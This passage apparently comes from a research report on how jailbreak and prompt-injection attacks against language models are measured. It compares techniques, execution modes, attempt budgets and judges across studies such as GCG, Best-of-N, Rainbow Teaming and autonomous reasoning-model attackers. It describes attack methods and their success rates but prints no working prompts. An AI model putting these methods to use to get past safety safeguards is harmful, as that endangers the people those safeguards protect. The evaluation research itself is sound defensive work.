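| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals | Total |
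|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | 78 | 108 | 125 | 53 | 0 | 13 | 377 |
| System and tool hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 | 0 | 68 |
| Information exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 35 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 27 |
| Total | 110 | 122 | 132 | 61 | 49 | 33 | 507 |

Cramér's *V* measures how strongly two sets of categories are associated. It runs from 0, for no association, to 1, for the strongest association possible. The calculation starts with the count that each cell would have if target and technique were unrelated:

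*E* = (row total × column total) / *N*,

where *N* is the number of items in the whole table. For hijacking by indirect injection, *E* is 68 × 49 / 507, or about 6.57. The observed count, *O*, is 45.

The next step adds up the differences between observed and expected counts over all the cells:

χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E*.

The hijacking cell alone contributes about 225 of a total of 407. Larger tables give larger totals, so the last step adjusts for size:

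*V* = √(χ² / (*N* × (*k* − 1))),

where *k* is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. Here *k* is 4, so *V* = √(407 / (507 × 3)), or about 0.52. By the usual rules of thumb, that is a strong association. It would suggest that an attacker's target largely determines the technique.

Without the indirect-injection column, *N* falls to 458, χ² to about 118 and *V* to about 0.29. Much of the association therefore comes from this one column, which represents a route. Of its 49 categories, 45 concern hijacking, and Iyer and colleagues explain that instructions planted in outside data work mainly on models that can call tools. The high *V* therefore largely reflects a link between route and target.

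Deleting the column is a crude correction because it also removes 45 of the 68 categories in the hijacking row. One could instead keep all 49 categories in the column and count them as instructional, because injected text is usually disguised as an instruction. *V* is then about 0.36, still well below 0.52.

None of these figures measures the dependence between technique and execution mode. They also count categories in a taxonomy, not attacks. Iyer and colleagues added 106 of the 507 categories from the security literature or their own reasoning about threats, without finding an example in their papers. Splitting any category in two would change the counts. A test of statistical significance would therefore mean little here.

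A table of techniques against modes could easily contain the same error. If someone listed "optimized suffix" as a technique, every attack in that row would be optimized by definition, and the table would show a strong dependence that came from the label.

### Systems that vary one and hold the other fixed

Some researchers have built the separation into their software. In the h4rm3l language, an attack is a short program whose steps each change a text, for instance by encoding it, translating it or wrapping it in a role-play. The program contains no harmful request of its own, so the same attack can be applied to any request. Doumbouya and colleagues wrote 22 known attacks in this language, including several that people had devised by hand, and then used a separate search to write new ones.

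In each round of the search, a language model writes 20 new programs based on 15 examples. The system tests each new program on five harmful requests and adds those that beat the average to its pool of examples. Because the language and the search are separate, Doumbouya and colleagues could change one at a time. With GPT-4o as the target, choosing examples by their past success worked better than choosing them at random, and the 20 best programs averaged a success rate of over 80% by the tenth round. The team then restricted the programs to two general-purpose steps instead of the specialized ones people had designed. With this restriction, the 20 best programs averaged less than 70% even after 80 rounds. How well a search does therefore depends on the techniques available to it.

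The separation in h4rm3l is incomplete. A step can run any code and call other language models, so one step could contain a whole search loop.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) keeps the mode fixed and varies the technique. Its grid crosses ten risk categories, such as fraud, with ten attack styles, such as role-play, misspellings and manipulation by authority. In this report's terms, these are harm categories and techniques. Each cell holds the best prompt found so far for that combination. The system repeatedly takes a prompt from one cell and has a language model rewrite it for another, changing first the risk and then the style. A second model compares the target's responses to the new prompt and to the one already in the cell, and the system keeps the prompt that drew the more unsafe response.

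After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 prompts worked against each of two small Llama models, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. A single search procedure could therefore find a working prompt for almost every combination of harm and technique. Moving prompts between combinations also worked better than improving the prompt for each combination separately, which suggests that a prompt developed for one kind of harm or technique is a useful starting point for others.

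However, a full grid can contain less variety than it appears to. Each prompt carries the label that the rewriting model was told to aim for, and no classifier checks the result. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap. When they turned off a filter that rejects near-copies, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the search reused effective prompts in many cells, and a measure of similarity between prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79. Even so, *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes using such a grid, with 10 risks and 12 styles, to collect 800 prompts for safety training.

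### What the testing tools call a technique

PyRIT, a Microsoft toolkit, has separate components for prompts, attacks, converters, targets and scorers. A converter changes a prompt, for example by translating it or putting it in a Word document, and users can stack several. An attack is the procedure that sends prompts to a target. *PyRIT* (2024), the paper that introduced the toolkit, describes uses that range from converting a prompt and sending it once to having half a dozen models refine a multi-turn attack. A user can therefore keep the same converter when switching from a single message to a multi-turn attack. The simplest multi-turn attack Microsoft provides is a loop of generating, scoring and trying again.

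But PyRIT uses the word "technique" more broadly. Microsoft's documentation defines a technique as one configured attack, separate from its objective. The configuration can include the attack procedure, the maximum number of turns, the width and depth of a search tree, the converters, and the attacking model with its instructions. The same role-play sent once and refined by a tree search would count as two techniques. This definition makes sense for a tool whose users want to pick something they can run. The parts remain separate settings, so an analyst can still recover what the text does and how the system produced it. According to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*, PyRIT 1.0.0, released in July 2026, introduced an architecture based on registries of techniques, targets, converters and scorers. Microsoft admits that attacks don't always fit the components neatly.

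OpenAI's *Red teaming* guide suggests Promptfoo for open-source testing. Promptfoo's *Architecture* describes three main parts: plugins that generate harmful inputs for a particular type of vulnerability, strategies that modify and deliver those inputs, and targets that receive them. Plugins correspond roughly to objectives and harm categories. Because they are separate from strategies, a user can combine any risk with any attack.

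Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* combines technique and delivery in a single category, strategies, which it defines as techniques for delivering payloads. The list includes Base64, academic framing, GCG, tree search and Crescendo. Its main headings are "static" and "dynamic", which roughly describe execution mode, and "multi-turn", which describes interaction shape. It lists academic framing under "dynamic" next to GCG, although a person could write such a request in a minute.

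This makes Promptfoo's estimates of effectiveness hard to interpret. It estimates that Base64 raises the attack success rate by 20–30%, GCG by 0–10%, and tree search by 60–80%. A user who compares Base64 with tree search is comparing an encoding with a way of finding prompts, so they can't tell whether the technique or the mode is responsible for the difference. Users can avoid this problem with Promptfoo's "layer" option, which applies strategies in sequence. They can run an iterative search, encode the result, and compare this with encoding alone.

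### Techniques that only a search would find

GCG also provides the best objection to separating technique from mode. No person would have written its suffixes, and researchers understood how they work only after studying the model's internals. The search seems to have created the technique as well as the text. If every new mode brings its own techniques, a list of techniques will partly duplicate a list of modes.

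In an experiment in *Claudini*, agents had to develop algorithms for finding 15 input tokens that make a model output ten random tokens. One readable solution is to tell the model to repeat the ten tokens, but only the agent running on GPT-5.5 found it. Search may therefore favor unreadable text even where an ordinary instruction would work.

The objection is right that technique and delivery are statistically related. Unreadable suffixes almost always come from a search, so anyone who sees one can guess how it was found. But a technique's origin doesn't limit how people can use it later, and Mao and colleagues provide evidence that a technique can remain usable after the process that found it has ended.

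Their agent attacks other AI agents and records why an attack worked, not just its text. It must state a hypothesis before designing the attack, so that it can't invent an explanation afterwards. It keeps an explanation only after at least three confirmations, including a successful attack, and only if confirmations sufficiently outnumber failures. In one example, six routine edits to a configuration file together removed a security check. The agent stored the explanation that individually harmless changes can together disable a safeguard, which a person could understand and apply.

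The researchers then tried each stored explanation once on new tasks, without search or feedback. Across 18 settings, these attempts succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best of five rival methods that reused stored attacks, strategies or programs. The techniques still worked when the delivery mode changed from agentic to nearly scripted.

The advantage over simply replaying published prompts was smaller. Prompts already published by the test sets' designers succeeded about 37% of the time on average, and they did slightly better than the stored explanations on one of the three test sets. Mao and colleagues had a capable language model turn each explanation into an attack, so their result doesn't show that an unaided person could do the same.

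New modes may also create fewer techniques than the objection implies. The search in h4rm3l produced attacks in Morse code, Pig Latin and ROT13, none of which were in its initial examples. But all three are old ways of disguising text, and Doumbouya and colleagues think other encodings in the examples, such as Base64, probably prompted them. The agents in *Claudini* produced few new ideas, and these mainly helped the search escape when it got stuck, without necessarily changing what a suffix does to the model. *Claudini* attributes this more to the experimental setup than to limits on the agents' abilities, so later agents may be more inventive.

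A list of techniques therefore has to allow new entries, in case a search finds text that fits none of the existing ones.

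## What an attack success rate measures

An attack's success rate depends on how many tries the attacker had, how the researchers counted them, and who or what judged the answers, as well as on the technique. Papers usually attach the rate to the name of the attack, as in "GCG, 31%", which can lead readers to treat it as a property of the technique alone.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) use a comparison that Yangsibo Huang and colleagues published in 2023 to illustrate the problem. Huang's team introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks each token, such as temperature, which determines how random each choice is. On Llama 2 13B, the team reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their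 attack was more effective.

The two attacks had very different numbers of chances to succeed. Generation Exploitation sampled 8 responses from each of 49 combinations of settings, for a total of 392 per request. A scoring model picked the response that looked most harmful, and the judge ruled on that one. GCG searched for 500 steps, then generated a single response per request with the final suffix for the judge to rule on. Generation Exploitation's 0.89 therefore estimates how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while GCG's 0.31 estimates how often a single response does.

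Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical study that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. A larger sample wouldn't fix the comparison. A fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, using suffixes from different steps of its search. The models tested are old, so the two rates don't show how vulnerable current systems are, but the same mistake is possible with any model.

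### What the rate is supposed to estimate

Chouldechova and colleagues define what a success rate should estimate with a *probabilistic threat model*, which has three parts:

- *s*, the success criterion, which returns 1 if a response to a request counts as the unwanted result and 0 if it doesn't
- *D*, the distribution of harmful requests that the attacker might make
- *C*, the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access, information and resources

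An attack success rate estimates the probability that an attack under conditions *C* succeeds, by the standard of *s*, on a request drawn from *D*. Researchers can't observe this probability directly, so they use a finite list of requests in place of *D* and a judge in place of *s*. *C* includes most aspects of delivery, such as the execution mode and the attempt budget.

Two attack success rates are comparable if the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing and each rate is a good estimate of its own probability. Chouldechova and colleagues call the first condition conceptual coherence and the second measurement validity. The comparison of Generation Exploitation with GCG fails the first condition, so it would mislead even if the judge labeled every response correctly.

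The same attempts can produce different success rates under different counting rules. Suppose a researcher tries two templates on 100 requests. One works on 50 of them, and the other works on 30 different ones. The success rate is 80% if a request counts as broken when either template works, 50% if the researcher reports only the better template, and 40% if they divide the 80 successes by the 200 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers use the name "Top-1" for both of the first two rules, and that many papers don't define their rate clearly or include its calculation in their published code.

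### More tries, same technique

The effect of repetition follows from a short calculation. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent, all *K* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>.

With *p* = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in 10 tries, 63% in 100 and 98% in 392. An attack that works once in a hundred responses would score above 0.89 under the rule Huang and colleagues applied to Generation Exploitation.

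The formula doesn't describe PAIR or other attacks that learn from earlier replies, because their tries aren't independent. It also fails if the tries don't differ. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found this problem in their own experiment. They had sent the same disguised request 100 times to a model at temperature 0, where it nearly always gives the same answer, so they had in effect made only one attempt. They reran everything at a higher temperature, and they suggest counting how many of the responses are distinct to check for this problem.

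Repeating a request can get a model to comply without any jailbreak technique. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on 160 requests and reported that Llama 2 7B complied with 31% of the requests when asked once, in plain words. Chouldechova and colleagues asked each of the same requests 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of them. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on this model, also with about 50 chances per request, and most of the others had scored below 60%.

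The 83% is not good evidence of how dangerous Llama 2 7B was. Chouldechova and colleagues used their own judge, so the figure isn't exactly comparable with the 88%, and the temperature of 2.0 was unusually high. Many of the requests also weren't clearly harmful. Of the ten about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. The result does show that a method allowed 50 attempts needs to beat 50 plain repetitions before its success can be attributed to its technique.

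Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, later found the same effect at an ordinary temperature. They sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models. None succeeded with one response per request, but with 100 responses per request, between 50% and 100% did, depending on which of three automated judges scored the responses. An informal manual check found that about 42% succeeded.

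Nguyen and colleagues also reversed a ranking by changing the number and arrangement of tries. They compared DeepInception, a template that wraps the request in a layered science-fiction story, with a method that repeatedly rewords the request. On the model Vicuna, DeepInception scored 32% with one response per request, and rewording scored 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When they gave DeepInception five responses and rewording a single search of up to five rounds, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewording fell to 16%. The change also left rewording with fewer starting points, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. A reader who saw only one of the comparisons would still draw the wrong conclusion about which technique is stronger.

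### Why the average is not enough

Even an accurate one-try success rate doesn't determine the success rate over many tries, because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose an attack has an average success rate of 1%. If each try has a 1% chance of working on every request, 100 tries will succeed at least once on about 63% of requests. If the attack always works on 1% of requests and never works on the rest, 100 tries will still succeed on 1%.

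These two cases are the extremes. With *n* requests, the expected success rate after *K* tries is

ASR(*K*) = (1/*n*) Σ [1 − (1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>*K*</sup>],

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the chance of success on request *i*. For a given average, this is highest when all requests are equally hard and lowest when each one either always succeeds or never does. A one-try rate of 1% is therefore compatible with anything from 1% to 63% after 100 tries.

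Real systems fall in between. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every case had the same 4.7% chance and the attempts were independent, the formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. This is close to the measured rate at ten attempts but far too high at 100, probably because some cases are much harder than average.

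The spread of difficulty also explains a result from Chouldechova and colleagues, who repeated Huang's experiment on two Llama 2 models with 49 responses for each combination of settings. The one-try success rate stayed near 20% for most settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, while more of those with almost no chance gained a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the one-try average, but the best-of-49 rate rose because repetition helps most with requests that have a small chance of success. Huang and colleagues took the higher rates as a sign that some settings make models more vulnerable, but Chouldechova and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the counting rule combined with settings that let responses vary.

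Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this spread into a forecast. They assume that the success chances of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of tries *N*, this gives

ASR(*N*) ≈ 1 − *c* × *N*<sup>−α</sup>,

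where *c* depends on α and β. A small α means that many requests have chances close to zero, so repetition pays off slowly. If α is 0.3, for example, ten times as many tries roughly halve the share of requests that still resist.

Feng and colleagues tested the forecast by making 100 tries per request and predicting the success rate at 1,000 tries. Their estimate was off by 1.7 percentage points on average. Inserting each request's measured rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup> gave an estimate that was off by 12.0 points. If all 100 tries at a request fail, this formula gives a success rate of zero for any number of tries, although each try may have a one in 500 chance of succeeding.

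Their data also include two attacks whose ranking depends on the number of tries allowed, so neither is stronger in general. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the letters of a request did worse on the first try than suffixes from a model trained to write them. The random changes overtook the suffixes at 15 tries, and by 1,000 tries they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the suffixes.

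The same applies to defenses. Zhang and colleagues tested two of them on the model Gemma-2-9B, with 100 requests and 100 tries at each. The first defense stopped 99.8% of individual tries and the second stopped 95.6%, but the attacker eventually succeeded on 12 requests against the first and only 10 against the second. About 440 of the 10,000 tries got past the second defense, compared with about 20 for the first, but they were concentrated on fewer requests.

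### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced Best-of-N, the clearest case of a simple technique that gains from repetition. A program makes small random changes to a request, such as shuffled letters and odd capitals, and sends it. If the model refuses, the program makes new random changes to the original request, without using the refusal to guide them.

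On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single plain request worked 0.6% of the time. Best-of-N succeeded on 41% of 159 requests within 100 tries and on 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o it reached 89% within 10,000. The results roughly followed a power law,

−log(ASR) = *a* × *N*<sup>−*b*</sup>,

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply a *b* of about 0.28, which would put the success rate at 1,000 tries at about 62%. Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to the first 1,000 tries and used it to predict the rate at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text.

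The random changes add to what repetition alone achieves. After 500 tries, Best-of-N had succeeded on between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests as plain repetition at temperature 1 on the three models compared. But when Hughes and colleagues sent successful text prompts again, they got a harmful answer only about 30% of the time. The changes seem to work mainly by making the tries more varied.

Adding a second technique to an attack can greatly reduce the number of tries it needs. Hughes and colleagues collected harmful answers that jailbroken models had given to other requests, and put 100 of these examples in front of each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples alone worked on 6.3% of requests. Adding them to Best-of-N cut the number of tries needed to reach a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274. The gain from the examples is easy to see because the search procedure and the target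 stayed the same. A single success rate for "Best-of-N with examples" would not have shown it.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. In Biroli's model, the exponent grows slowly with the number of tries instead of staying constant, so the share of requests for which no try has succeeded eventually shrinks faster than the law predicts. This fits the earlier results, in which forecasts were consistently too low for the models that Best-of-N broke most often. Biroli also separates the number of altered prompts from the number of responses to each, which Best-of-N usually combines. Drawing several responses per prompt can sometimes use computing power better than altering the prompt every time. Biroli tested five open models of at most 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding random noise to their internal representation of the text.

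The success rates from 2024 are a poor guide to current models, which resist fixed disguises much better. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, applied six fixed disguises, including ciphers and role-play templates, to 7,826 harmful requests. The disguises succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. TAP, an attack that searches a tree of prompts, succeeded in 8.5% and 5.0%, respectively.

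These rates also define an attempt differently. An attempt with TAP is a whole search on one request, whereas fixed disguises had six attempts per request. Counting by request would raise the rate for fixed disguises on Opus 4.8 to at most 1.0%, which assumes that all 80 successes were on different requests. TAP would therefore still have the higher success rate, at least with these budgets. But six attempts per request can't show what thousands of random variations would achieve.

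Repetition still helps prompt injection succeed on models newer than those of 2024. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's documentation for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reports that injections against a system operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked. A success rate for "prompt injection against Opus 4.6" therefore means little without the setting and the number of attempts.

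### When the judge's errors depend on the technique

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a real success, or it can count a failure as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues show how these mistakes change a one-try success rate. If α is now the true rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts.

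Suppose two techniques each actually succeed on half of all requests. For the first, the judge recognizes 90% of successes and wrongly accepts 30% of failures, so the measured rate is 60%. For the second, it recognizes 76% of successes and wrongly accepts 16% of failures, so the measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases. A comparison can therefore be unfair even when the same judge scores every technique with the same overall accuracy.

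Techniques can cause such differences because they change the form of the answer. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. This attack scored 96.0% with a judge that only looked for typical words of refusal, the highest of the eight attacks they tested. It scored 2.7%, the lowest, with a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna answers they examined, the model had only translated the request back into English, which neither refused the request nor helped with it.

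No judge in the study was consistently stricter than the others. A third judge, a trained classifier, gave the translation attack a success rate of 62.7% but found no successes for DeepInception, while the language model gave DeepInception 37.3%. The classifier may have had trouble recognizing harmful content inside a story. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem with requests disguised as code. Their two judges differed by up to 40 percentage points, and each judge sometimes gave the higher rate.

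False positives matter more when each request is tried many times. If a model always refuses, but the judge mistakes 1% of its refusals for successes independently of one another, 100 tries produce at least one apparent success on 63% of requests. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) lists each judge's false positive rate separately because these errors directly inflate the measured success rate. To catch such errors, Hughes and colleagues read every answer their judge had flagged.

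The effect appears large in Franco's data. A fast scorer flagged apparent successes during each attack, and a panel of five other models later re-judged them, confirming a success only if at least four voted for it. On Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed about 55% of the flagged answers for both TAP and PAP, but only 15.5% for PAIR. Working backward from the confirmed successes gives scorer-only success rates of about 49% for PAIR and about 16% for TAP. After the panel's review, the rates were 7.7% for PAIR and 8.5% for TAP.

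All three methods mostly reword requests, so technique may not be the cause of the difference in judge error. PAIR ran in eight parallel streams of up to 12 rounds each, while TAP had three rounds, so PAIR probably had more chances to find an answer that the scorer would wrongly count as a success. PAIR also covered only some of the requests. A difference in judge error between two named attacks can therefore come from their delivery as well as their technique.

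The threshold for success can also change which model appears more vulnerable. When an attack needed four votes to count as a success, TAP and PAP combined had a success rate of 8.2% against Fable 5.1 and 5.8% against Opus 4.8. When it needed only one vote, the rates were 9.9% against Fable 5.1 and 10.4% against Opus 4.8.

### What a result should report

A success rate is interpretable if the report of it states the technique, route, execution mode, attempt budget, access and counting rule. The counting rule should include the judge and the threshold for success. For the comparison of Generation Exploitation with GCG, the entries would be:

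| | Generation Exploitation | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | None: the request is unchanged | Unreadable suffix |
| Route | Direct | Direct |
| Execution mode | Scripted, from a fixed list of settings | Optimized |
| Attempt budget | 392 responses per request | 500 search steps, then one response |
| Access | Control of the sampling settings | The model's weights |
| Counting rule | Judge rules on the highest-scoring of 392 responses | Judge rules on the only response |
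| Success rate | 0.89 | 0.31 |

Five of the six entries above the success rate differ, so the gap of 0.58 can't be attributed to any one of them. A researcher would isolate the technique by changing only the text, and the mode by keeping the technique and changing how the attempts are produced.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at several budgets and sampling as many responses to the unmodified requests as to the attack, to separate the technique's effect from the effect of extra attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues add that researchers should check whether answering the test requests would really be harmful, and should measure the judge's errors separately for each target and each attack method.

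AI companies differ in how much they publish about attack success over repeated attempts. VentureBeat compared documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported prompt injection results for several numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10 and 100. OpenAI reported a single score, and neither Google nor Meta showed how success grew with repeated attempts.

The execution mode matters even when every attempt fails. Willison (2026) warned that 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection give no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, we could be 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt was below about 0.05%. At 0.05%, another 1,000 attempts of the same kind would still have a 39% chance of at least one success. The 6,000 failures put no limit on the success rate of other kinds of attempts, such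 as those from a search program that learns from each failure.

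## Experiments that compare people, scripts, optimizers and agents

A success rate from one execution mode is a poor guide to the rate in another unless someone has tested both on the same targets. Several teams have run such tests, and two of the largest comparisons between people and programs reached opposite results. In one, users who automated their attacks had a success rate 22 percentage points higher than users who typed by hand. In the other, people broke every target, while a search program broke about two thirds of them.

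### More attempts or better ones

The comparison that favored automation uses data from Crucible, a website where the security company Dreadnode sets puzzles involving language models. In a typical puzzle, users try to extract a secret string from a model's system prompt, either by typing into a chat window or by connecting a program. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 puzzles over 400 days, mostly against older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Users who automated at least some of their attempts on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

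The choice of puzzles doesn't explain the gap. Weighting each puzzle's manual success rate by the number of users who automated their attacks on it gives about 48%, almost the same as the overall manual rate.

The difference in the number of attempts is large enough to explain the whole gap, even if the programs' attempts were no better than the people's. An automated session averaged 472.5 attempts and a manual one 8.0. Across the whole data set, 1.97% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt independently had that chance, 8 attempts would produce at least one success about 15% of the time, and 472 almost always would. These figures are only a rough guide, because success rates ranged from 0.03% to 28% across puzzles and users averaged about three sessions per puzzle.

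Users also chose their own mode. Only about 5% of user-puzzle pairs involved any automation, and people who write programs to solve puzzles probably have more skill and patience than average. Another bias works against automation, because someone who solves a puzzle by hand in two minutes has no reason to write a program. This may be why users who mixed the two modes solved 63.1% of their puzzles and those who only automated solved 76.9%. It also makes the solving times hard to interpret. Successful manual users took a median of 1.5 minutes and successful automated users took 11.6, but automation was rarely used on the quick puzzles.

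The labels depend partly on the number of requests in a session. Mulla and colleagues first labeled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and most of those with 10 or fewer as manual. They then trained a classifier, which relied most heavily on the number of requests, and had language models review the likely cases. The "automated" label also combines the scripted and optimized modes.

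Mulla and colleagues distinguish execution method from technique. They report that techniques usually associated with human creativity had a success rate 37.1 points higher when users automated them. Of their comparisons, this one comes closest to varying only the execution method. But the paper doesn't say how many attempts the figure is based on or how the team assigned techniques, and the automated users presumably made many more attempts here too.

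People outperformed a search program in the comparison that tested indirect prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues offered $20,000 in prizes to contestants who wrote text for a tool result that an AI agent would read. On 29 combinations of task, model and defense, the researchers also ran the program, which used a language model to rewrite earlier attempts based on scores and feedback. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 combinations, while the program succeeded in 20 (69%), with up to 800 queries for each combination.

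These figures compare many people with a single run of the program. Up to about 500 people tried each scenario, while the program had no restarts, even though its results varied widely from run to run. One run of the program did about as well as the best of the three contestants who attempted all 29 scenarios. That contestant succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. This comparison is also uneven, because contestants put more effort into some scenarios than others.

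Counting successes by submission would make the same people look weak. MELON is a defense that runs the agent a second time on a harmless task and checks whether the agent makes the same tool calls. With MELON in place, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any of six models, although the contestants as a group defeated every challenge.

In both studies, the side that did better had more chances, through more attempts per session on Crucible and more attackers per scenario in the contest. Neither study restricted the techniques that people or programs could use.

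### When the conversation or the technique changes too

An older comparison found a much larger advantage for people. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced testers attack four defended versions of the small model Llama 3 8B. For each of 240 harmful requests, up to three testers had 30 minutes each in a chat window. The team compared their results with those of six automated attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR.

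On the three defenses with public code, people's success rates were 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the automated attacks' rates, even when a request counted as broken if any of the six automated attacks worked on it. On the fourth defense, CYGNET, people succeeded 70.4% of the time, while the automated attacks in its original paper had never succeeded. People also had more success against CYGNET than against a related defense that had done worse against automated attacks. A ranking of defenses from one mode of attack may therefore not hold in another.

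However, the automated attacks sent only one message, while people could build up to a request over a conversation, and 91.6% of the people's successful attacks used more than one message. Separating the effect of the attacker from that of the number of messages would require testing both people and programs with one message and with several. Li and colleagues ran only two of these four conditions. They left out Crescendo, an automated multi-turn attack, because its code wasn't public at the time. They urge caution in comparing the success rates and suggest limiting people to one message in a later study.

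Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao (2025), in *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models*, kept every attack to a single message but changed the technique together with the mode. They tested human-written prompts from online communities against prompts from GCG, AutoDAN and TAP, using 200 prompts per type. Their targets were four older models, including Llama 2 7B, where the results were:

| Source of the prompts | Usual technique | Success rate on Llama 2 7B |
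|---|---|---|
| GCG | Unreadable suffix | 9.0% |
| TAP | Rewording | 3.0% |
| People | Personas and invented scenarios | 1.5% |
| AutoDAN | Role-play | 0.0% |

Optimizers produced both the most and the least successful types, so the mode can't explain the ranking. The researchers had also optimized the GCG and TAP prompts against Llama 2, while people had written the other prompts for different models or for no model in particular.

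The success rates are too low for the judge, GPT-4, to rank the attacks reliably. GPT-4 agreed with human reviewers on 80% to 90% of the answers from Llama 2, depending on the attack. Every agreement rate in the paper is a multiple of 10%, which suggests that reviewers checked only about ten answers for each combination of attack and model. If a tenth of GPT-4's verdicts are wrong, those errors could account for all of GCG's apparent successes. The paper also gives two different success rates for GCG on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.5% in its overview and 15.5% in its results for transferred attacks.

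These two studies use "human" to mean different things. Li and colleagues' testers read each reply and decided what to try next. Downey-Webb and colleagues took finished prompts from websites and sent them with a program, so discovery was manual but delivery was scripted. Their low success rate for human-written prompts is not evidence of how well a person would do in a live conversation with the same model.

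### Attackers that share a mode

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, tested attackers that plan their own conversations. They told four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, to get harmful instructions out of nine other models. Each attacker had a set of 70 harmful requests, ten turns per conversation and no human help after the start.

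The study counts a request as broken if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced an answer with the highest harm score. This happened for 68 of the 70 requests, which gives the headline success rate of 97.14%. Against single targets, the four attackers together broke 90% of requests for DeepSeek-V3, 61.4% for GPT-4o and 2.9% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

As a control, Hagendorff and colleagues sent the requests directly to each target. The highest success rate was 4.3%, on DeepSeek-V3, far below the 90% achieved through conversation. But the conversations differed from the control in mode, technique, interaction shape and number of chances, so the difference can't be attributed to the attackers' ability to plan.

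The differences among the attackers are more informative here. All four had the same instructions, requests, targets and number of turns, but their success rates across the nine targets were:

| Attacker | Requests broken on at least one target |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.0% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.9% |

Qwen3 often revealed its plans to the target, and sometimes mistook its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Testing only Qwen3 might have suggested that autonomous attackers are harmless, while testing only DeepSeek-R1 would have suggested the opposite. An experiment with one attacker per mode can't separate the effect of the mode from the attacker's ability.

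These attackers fit the agentic mode only loosely. They planned their conversations and chose among techniques, but they had no tools, and their instructions included a list of techniques to try. Hagendorff and colleagues found that the attackers mostly kept to the list and showed little creativity beyond it. Of the attacker messages the researchers classified, about 85% used flattery or rapport-building, and 69% used an educational or research framing. The results show that a model can apply known techniques persistently, but provide little evidence that it can find new ones.

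### With and without feedback

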